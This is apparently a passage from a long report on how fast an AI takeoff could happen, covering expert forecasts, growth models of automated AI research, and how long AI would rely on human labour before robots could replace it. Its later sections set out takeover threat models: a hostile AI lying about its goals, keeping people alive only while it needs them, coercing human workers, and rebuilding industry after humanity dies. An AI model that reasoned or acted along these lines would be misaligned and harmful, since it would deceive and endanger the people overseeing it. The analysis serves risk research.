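Some people have changed their forecasts since those surveys. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey had expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

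Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI better than any human expert, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Patel and Erdil mainly disagree about when AI will arrive, and neither directly forecasts how long a takeoff would last. Erdil's 20% covers both a week-long explosion in 2028 and a two-year explosion that begins almost at once, but not a sudden one in 2035. Byrnes's 2025 estimate of zero to two years is a duration, but it applies only if a new kind of AI replaces language models.

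It's tempting to subtract one of Patel's dates from the other and conclude that the gap will be a year or two. But subtracting dates can be badly misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three futures are equally likely:

- AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040.
- Both arrive in 2035, a few days apart.
- Both arrive in 2040, a few days apart.

The forecaster thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence will take days, even though their median dates for the two, 2035 and 2040, are five years apart. Researchers therefore have to ask people directly how long they expect a takeoff to last.

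Larger panels have also forecast how capable AI will become. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outdoes every human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. This is not a forecast of takeoff speed, because AI could reach those abilities through a decade of steady improvement or in a single month.

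### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts like these. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year difference is a reason not to read much into a two-year figure.

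The format of a question also affects the answers. Some respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, while others gave the number of years until that probability reached a fixed level. The first group gave even odds that AI could do every task within 34 years, and the second group gave even odds within 17. Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both used fixed numbers of years in their takeoff questions. Their respondents might have predicted a faster takeoff if they had been asked how long it would take, although Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

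The choice of intervals may also affect the answers. Respondents who see "hours, days or five years" might assume that a takeoff of hours is a serious possibility, which they might never consider if they saw "two years or thirty". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment on a related question, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human survival. The graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events.

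Selection bias is another difficulty, though probably a smaller one for the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about AI, offered participants $50, and found no sign of a large bias in who replied. But even a perfect sample of AI researchers would consist of people who are good at building AI, not necessarily at predicting it.

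Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts we could use to judge their accuracy, and the same is true of takeoff, since nobody has yet watched an AI go from human level to superintelligence. They also describe a tendency, in a fairly small set of old predictions, to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the prediction was made.

Forecasts of smaller steps can be checked, and a recent one was too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) of the length of the longest tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours.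 On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that the forecasters expected by December had appeared within 18 days. This is a reason to take fast scenarios a little more seriously, although doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete is still very far from a takeoff.

None of these surveys included a question about how long humans would have to respond. AI researchers might not be the best people to answer one. They know a lot about how quickly AI improves, but much less about how long a company's board or a government would take to agree to switch off a dangerous system.

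## Models and measurements of how fast AI could improve its own software

Growth models of takeoff are easier to check than experts' opinions, because they calculate its speed from a few quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Most recent models deal only with software, which would have to provide nearly all of the improvement for a takeoff to happen within a week.

### The growth equation

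The models track software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all of a company's AI research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and this larger workforce improves the software further. But good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

The balance between these two effects depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles. In the simplest version of the model, research output is proportional to effort:

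*daily gain in efficiency = constant × research effort × efficiency^(1 − 1/r)*

It's easiest to see what this means by asking how long each doubling takes. If r = 2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 71%, as long. If r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much work and has twice as many researchers, so the pace stays the same. If r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes

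*2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)*

times as long as the previous one. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose r = 2 and the first doubling takes 30 days. The second takes 21 days, the third 15, and the sixth just over five. The six doublings make the software 64 times as efficient and take about 90 days in total. For all six to fit into a week, the first would have to take about 2.3 days.

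Other values of r give these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Six doublings, if the first takes 30 days | Longest first doubling that fits all six into a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 429 days | 12 hours |
| 1 | 100% | 180 days | 28 hours |
| 1.2 | 89% | 137 days | 37 hours |
| 2 | 71% | 90 days | 2.3 days |
| 3 | 63% | 76 days | 2.8 days |
| Infinite (ideas never get harder to find) | 50% | 59 days | 3.6 days |

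Once r is well above 1, its exact value matters less than you might expect. For a takeoff to fit into a week, the first doubling would have to take less than four days, even if ideas never got harder to find. Whether a takeoff could happen that quickly therefore depends mostly on how fast research is already moving when AI takes it over.

Six doublings is only an example, since nobody knows how many separate human-level AI from superintelligence. The equation also can't hold forever. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 30 days, infinitely many doublings would take only 102 days, so something would have to slow progress down before then. But if the equation held for long enough, all the doublings after the eighth would fit into less than a week. People who noticed nothing for the first three months of such a takeoff might then have only days to respond.

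### Estimates of r and of the first doubling

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence on the value of r. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They rely mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are so uncertain that only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and another runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

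These estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some ideas only help much when there is a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, r might be lower than estimates based on historical data. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, so their results depend on how they defined each subfield.

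Chan and colleagues convert r into a speed, starting from estimates that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. They average the results for the three subfields and use a version of the equation in which output rises faster than effort, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. In this calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

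That calculation starts at today's pace, but research might speed up suddenly when AI takes it over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times higher or lower. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

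Many of the AIs doing research would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish, so research wouldn't become thousands of times as fast. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 20 times for the initial speed-up and calls the estimates behind that range very speculative.

Together, these figures show how close six doublings in a week would be to what researchers consider possible. A doubling currently takes 4.5 months, or 137 days. If research suddenly became 20 times as fast, the first doubling would take about seven days, and with r = 2 all six would take about 20 days. If research became only twice as fast, the six doublings would take nearly seven months. For them to take a week, research would have to become about 58 times as fast.

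These guesses are rough enough that the true figure could easily be about a week instead of 20 days. But even 20 days requires the top of Forethought's range, a value of r above all three central estimates, and no delays for training or experiments.

### Three years in one, or eighteen months

Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, has tried to estimate the whole process, including how soon it would run into limits. In March 2025, he estimated that one year would most likely bring three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours.

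The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling every year. If three years of progress happened in one, three triplings would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million over that year, and each would also be more capable. 80,000 Hours reports that few people still think a takeoff could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. It says those who expect a fast takeoff think the explosion would last 3 to 12 months.

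Davidson's result depends partly on how efficient software could ever become, which is very hard to know. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author agreed that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range of estimates for this limit, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The author had estimated the limit by interviewing people and asking others to review the results. A higher limit would let the takeoff go further and reach a higher top speed, but it wouldn't shorten the first doubling.

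In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts 18 months, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The economist Li Gan uses this scenario to study agreements between rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's model, companies keep adding chips throughout takeoff, and a given amount of computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

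In Gan's model, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway up a scale of capability and about three more to reach the top. Progress is fastest in the last week, which covers about 7% of the scale. Gan chose the equations to fit an 18-month takeoff, so they aren't independent evidence that a takeoff would last that long. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario and repeats the main results with a 36-month takeoff.

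Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff. If nobody recognised the danger until then, people would have about three months to respond before an 18-month takeoff ended.

### Chips, training runs and the hardest tasks

Critics of the fast models argue that AI researchers would soon run short of resources, most obviously computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Their baseline model suggested that they can, but a second model that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems suggested that they can't.

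If the second model is right, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips. Better software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but it would also let companies train more powerful systems, and useful experiments might have to grow with them. Chan and colleagues accept that this could rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but reply that researchers can already predict some of the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and that AI could find better ways to do so. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

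Training time is a more direct objection to predictions of a takeoff within a week. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, and Chan and colleagues say it can take longer. To train an equally capable model in one day instead of three months, developers would need software that makes training about 90 times as efficient. That is more than the whole gain from six doublings, so none of the gain would be left to make the model more capable.

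Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training from scratch takes months but think there are ways around it. One is to keep improving a model that has already finished its main training. Forethought agrees that this takes much less time. For a takeoff within a week, improvements of this kind would probably have to be enough to get from human level to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

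The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks this kind of delay deserves much more attention. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he calls the time from one AI to its improved successor the "generation time". The standard equation leaves it out and treats improvement as continuous, which is why it allows infinitely many doublings in 102 days. If generation time has a minimum, growth can still be extremely fast, but not infinitely fast.

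Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI replaces human researchers and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth might continue at a steady, very high rate and eventually level off. The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AI is improving. Designing a new way to make chips can take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord doubts that an AI could get far by changing only its scaffold, because it would soon run out of useful changes.

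Long generations wouldn't guarantee a long warning, though. Ord points out that if AI did the research, each new model might be a much bigger step up from the last, so society would have no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company might start a three-month training run with an AI it could easily control and finish with one it couldn't. It could test partly trained versions along the way, but it might not choose to.

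Another criticism is that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

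In this model, the tasks that only people can do limit total research output. Using Tadepalli's figure for how well one task can make up for another, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited numbers of AIs can raise output to only about six times what people could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. AI capability therefore has to keep rising, or extra AI researchers stop being useful. Efficiency also has to rise, because otherwise the company would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

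Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving now, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by this rate, progress kept accelerating in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

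Even the simulations that count as explosions might be slow. If the return is 1.07, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the one before. Progress would become twice as fast only after about 15 doublings, a gain of roughly 40,000 times. The 49% is therefore the chance that progress keeps accelerating, and the chance of a takeoff within a week must be far lower. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, which could slow things further.

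None of these criticisms shows that a rapid takeoff is impossible. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two researchers discuss models they built with seven other economists. They say shortages of data, chips or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their own estimates as very loose, and they are least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, an effect the whole feedback loop depends on.

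### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research that give some idea of how strong the feedback already is. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as what AI completed with only high-level supervision from people. Sizov (2026) adds in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research and development*, that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work and that more than 30,000 AI agents were working at the company at once.

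Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March, so it then doubled about once a month. That is extremely fast, but a share can't keep doubling for long, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. The estimate also measures who leads the work, not how quickly the research advances. If people still do 100 tasks a month and AI does another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share is 26%, but the research may be hardly any faster. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objected that figures like this ignore how AI changes the work a company does.

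Anthropic also estimated directly, in its August 2026 risk report, that AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Under Tadepalli's formula, if AI could do exactly 26% of research tasks, unlimited numbers of AIs could make research at most 2.2 times as productive. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, because AI can probably do some tasks that people still lead.

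People disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic said that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed with Mythos, one of its most capable models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and suggests that making every researcher five times as fast would be enough. If that is right, a given improvement in AI would speed up research much more than Anthropic believes.

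Other measurements track how much people use AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much AI the company's researchers use, measured in dollars. The median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Much of the rise came after late July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. So the way people work can change within weeks of a new model arriving, even if the model took months to build.

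*My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI speeds up engineering less than it might seem to, because AI-written code tends to be sloppier and more often nobody fully understands how it works. It suggests that this matters less in AI research than you might expect, because many experiments are small and self-contained.

### Has anyone seen AI improve in days?

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models software and research tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours can complete half of the tasks that take these people 16 hours, though it may finish them much faster.

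The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. (METR also published a figure of about three hours for the same model, which is for tasks it completes 80% of the time.) Going from four minutes to 16 hours in about two years is nearly eight doublings, or about one every three months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by about 5% a week.

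METR's longest tasks take 16 hours, so the current set can't measure how far newer models exceed that. Ord also points out that a time horizon is partly a measure of reliability. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like METR's, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, around when companies started to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps. A new training method explains the speedup at least as well as self-improvement does, since AI did very little AI research in 2024.

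*Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's own measurements to describe a sharper jump with Mythos Preview. Its author suggests that the model may just have been larger than earlier ones, in which case later models might improve more slowly again. Even taken at face value, the jump means that progress was about four times as fast as usual for two months.

The only published gain made within days comes from a very small model. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated system that tried about 700 changes in one night to speed up the model's training. Twenty of them worked. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, and they also helped a model with twice as many layers.

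If every night brought the same gain, training efficiency would double in about six nights, surprisingly close to the 2.3 days needed in the example with r = 2. But a system can test hundreds of changes in a night only because a model this small trains quickly, and later nights would probably bring smaller gains as the easy changes ran out. The small model also couldn't do research, so making it better didn't improve the next night's work. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, warns that even systems that get better at improving themselves over a few generations may not keep accelerating. Stronger evidence for a takeoff within a week would be a leading AI that made itself noticeably better at research overnight and then gained even more the following night.

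## How long AI would need human labour to keep running

An AI that improved its own software within days would still need people to make its chips and to power and repair its data centres. It could take control while it still needed them, but this dependence would limit what it could do in a week without endangering itself. If it needed human workers for another ten years, it would have to keep enough of them alive and working, and some might find a way to resist.

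### What would fail first

In an online discussion with Byrnes, a critic estimated that if everyone died tonight, power grids would collapse within days, and an AI running on grid electricity would lose power within two weeks. Cooling systems also need electricity, so they would stop at the same time if they hadn't already broken down.

An AI with its own electricity could last much longer. An essay from AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts five to seven years. Byrnes thinks GPUs could last for decades if the AI kept them clean and ran them well below their maximum temperature. Eventually, though, the AI would need new GPUs, which come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. A few companies, in different parts of the world, dominate each step. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who says that a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even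 with all the right machines in place.

| What the AI needs | How long it would last if people disappeared |
|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Days, or two weeks at most |
| Cooling | No longer than the electricity |
| Spare parts, fuel and ores | Until stocks ran out, since mines and deliveries would stop at once |
| Chips already in use | 5 to 7 years, or perhaps decades with great care |
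| Solar panels | About 30 years |
| New chips | None, and each batch normally takes 14 to 24 weeks |

Byrnes argued that an AI could rebuild from a very small start. In his scenario, everyone is dead, but one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. It could search houses for more chips and panels, and run another copy of itself on each chip. If one robot broke, the other could fix it. The robots might not have to be very good, since students have spent about $20,000 to build a clumsy, fingerless robot that can vacuum and cook a meal. The AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but with everyone dead it would be under no time pressure. It could also use simpler and much slower chip-making machines than ours, because it wouldn't have to compete on price.

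The critic had assumed that the AI depended on the grid. Once Byrnes clarified that it didn't, the critic agreed that it could rebuild industry, though slowly and with great difficulty. They still disagreed about whether such a powerful AI would fit on one chip, because the critic expects the first ones to need far more computing power. An AI that needed a whole data centre couldn't run on a few solar panels from nearby roofs, so it could again run for only two weeks without human labour.

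AI Impacts also points out that the AI couldn't be sure in advance that its plan would work. Even with good robot hands, it would have to practise running a chip factory. People could notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. An AI that cared about the distant future would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had practised everything it needed them for. But waiting would also be risky if it expected them to shut it down soon.

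### Ten years or fifty

To be self-sufficient, AIs have to keep expanding as well as survive. According to Planned Obsolescence, expanding with hardware like today's would require them to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. They might also have to protect all of this from solar storms and their own pollution.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy today, its output would fall to zero. Farms have far more machines than they did a thousand years ago, but without people the machines would sit idle and nothing would be harvested.

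Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and likely within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first. She guesses that within about five years, human researchers would only slow the work down. The AIs produced by this research would need far less data to learn a new skill, including how to control a robot. Running the rest of industry would then mainly require making enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

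Lee thinks the delay comes from making enough robots and putting them to work. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most people still don't get their lunch from a robot. Lee suspects that the robots needed more engineering and human help than you would guess from watching one, and that delivering lunches wasn't very profitable. He doesn't think the company was waiting for a great breakthrough.

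Lee and Cotra disagree partly about whether robots' hands are limited more by their bodies or their brains. Lee points out that a human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This supports Cotra's view, because if a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, a good enough AI should be able to as well. Lee also says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, though people might have to fit machines with bigger knobs.

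Keeping robots repaired may be harder than giving them capable hands. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks down after a few days. If each robot breaks after a week of work and another robot needs a day to fix it, repairs take a seventh of all robot labour. If each repair takes a week, the robots can do nothing except repair each other. A company can still make money from such robots by paying people to fix them, but a self-sufficient AI can't rely on people for repairs.

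Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. So much depends on what individual workers know, such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that chip-making capacity is so scarce that companies will pay to train AI on this knowledge. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of ordinary parts that go into them, because companies may be slow to automate making those parts.

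The number of workers AI needs might matter more than when it will stop needing any. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, and Lee agreed. Cotra asked whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots could run with only a few thousand people. Lee thought it couldn't, because the remaining jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

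If AI needs 30 million people today, automating 99% of their work would still leave jobs for 300,000, and getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99%. Lee notes that Waymo's self-driving cars already handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take. But Cotra points out that a hostile AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of workers might find enough people who were willing to help or whom it could threaten. People would then have lost most of the protection that the AI's dependence on them gives, possibly years before it became self-sufficient.

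Cotra's and Lee's forecasts both start from 2026, not from the arrival of AGI. If AGI arrived next year, there would be very few useful robots, and it could depend on people for years even under Cotra's shorter forecast. If it arrived in 2045, companies might already have automated nearly everything for profit, leaving the AI much less to automate.

*Contra EY* starts from AGI and predicts that it would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people. Part of the argument is that even a pencil depends on loggers, graphite miners, ships, power stations and tens of millions of workers. Taking over existing factories wouldn't help much because, according to the commenter on chips, no factory in the world runs entirely by itself. Even highly automated ones make specific products, and people have to bring in the materials, adjust the machines and test or assemble what comes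 out.

The 30-year figure is based largely on how long people took to develop earlier technologies, such as the 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to mass-produced aeroplanes. These timelines are weak evidence of how long an AI would take if it could put millions of copies of itself to work on a problem. Some of the essay's other evidence is out of date. In 2022 it described robots that followed pre-programmed routes, whereas Binder reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But the objection that someone has to build the first automated factory, with parts that take months to arrive, is as strong as it was in 2022.

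### From ten thousand robots to ten million

An AI that could control robots well would still need a lot of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A robot working day and night could cover about three human shifts, so ten million good ones might replace the tens of millions of people who keep AI running. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million would take about ten doublings.

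| If the number of robots doubles every | 10,000 robots become 10 million in |
|---|---|
| Year | 10 years |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| Month | 10 months |
| Week | 10 weeks |
| 17 hours | 1 week |

The number of robots needed has relatively little effect on the timeline. Lee thinks replacing people might take between 100 million and a billion robots. Reaching a billion would take about 17 doublings, or 17 years instead of ten if each doubling took a year. Byrnes's AI, which starts with two robots, would need about 22 doublings to reach ten million.

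Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that once robots could build more robots without people, their number would at first double in about a year. One basis for this figure is that US manufacturers own buildings and machines worth about twice what they produce in a year, so if they made only buildings and machines, they could double them in about two years. Very good AI managers might cut that time by a factor of two to four.

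The second way is to ask how soon a robot would recover its price. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But robots multiplying that fast would need new factories within weeks, and a factory currently takes a year or two to build. Allowing for construction time lengthens the estimate to one to two years, and allowing for cheap AI labour shortens it to about a year. Forethought describes all of this as rough research.

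The number of robots should double faster as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought expects it to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings would then take about two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, five years and four months if it doubles after every third, and seven and a half years if it doubles after every fifth.

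Binder estimates a similar initial growth rate using US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He finds that an economy with no human workers could double its output roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods, mainly because it could reinvest nearly everything it produced. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and they gain little from extra factories without workers to staff them.

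But today's economy is poorly suited to this because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so Binder expects its first doubling after AGI to take several years. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots would grow much faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

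The longer series behind Binder's article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds delays and shortages to the calculation. With costlier raw materials, time for construction, and factories that run around the clock except for maintenance, the economy doubles about every 14 months. If people also consume a large part of the output, the doubling time rises to more than two years. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes ways to grow faster without new inventions. Companies with no human employees could do without offices and build cheap machines that wear out quickly. They could also build steel mills like those of 1947, which needed more workers than modern ones but less machinery. Such changes might reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

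Delays become more important as growth speeds up. The series uses a simple equation to show why:

*growth rate = rate without any delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)*

Suppose that robots and factories could double every week if new factories started work as soon as someone paid for them. A three-month delay would increase the doubling time to more than five weeks, so ten doublings would take about a year instead of ten weeks. Making the robots work even faster would help little, because most of the time would be spent waiting for new factories to start work.

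Energy also limits how fast machines can multiply. If building a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to generate enough energy for another panel, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they do. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposes a much lighter system, with panels like thin plastic sheets that last one year instead of 25. With factories, power lines and delays included, the system's shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month.

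Even with a doubling time of ten days, ten doublings would take more than three months. A robot takeover of industry within a week would need a doubling time of 17 hours, which is about 14 times faster. The ten-day figure also leaves out robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains than solar panels and might take longer to multiply. A commenter on the series suggested making machines five times smaller, because many industrial processes would then run about five times as fast. The commenter estimated that the economy as a whole could then double in five weeks, which is still far too slow for a takeover within a week.

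An AI might get robots sooner by letting people make them. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They expect that by the end of 2030, human-run factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. At the higher rates, the total might pass ten million in 2031 or 2032. That is much faster than ten yearly doublings, because production would draw on the world's car factories, parts suppliers and workers from the start.

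The first year of scaling up robot production would mostly be spent building factories. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Shortages like this eventually end, but not quickly.

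The number of humanoid robots can also be a misleading guide to whether AI still needs human labour. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) finds that humanoids could outnumber people by 2050 only if robots enormously sped up the production of more robots. But in the same model, robots could run production without people while humanoids were still fairly few, because many of the machines in an automated factory don't look like people. AI could therefore stop needing human labour even while people outnumbered humanoids a hundred to one.

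### Nanotechnology and the need for experiments

Self-replicating nanotechnology is the main alternative to robots for replacing human labour. Cotra's ten-year forecast allows for this. She thinks superintelligent AIs might direct people and robots in laboratories until they had produced something small, self-replicating and partly biological. Lee expects that enough clever AIs would eventually succeed, but thinks they might need decades.

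Living things show that self-replication is possible. Forethought points out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and that one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. Growing from one gram to a million tonnes takes about 40 doublings. Given enough food and space, duckweed would do this in less than 80 days and the bacterium in less than seven hours. An AI with a working design for self-replicating machines might therefore be able to build them up within a week.

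But duckweed only makes more duckweed, whereas the tiny machines would have to make chips, power lines and everything else that AI runs on to replace human industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that nothing like algae could power an economy, because algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Nanotechnology might do both, but it would need batteries and cables, which would keep its doubling time at around ten days to a month. If it could do everything locally and avoid the cables, it might double in several days.

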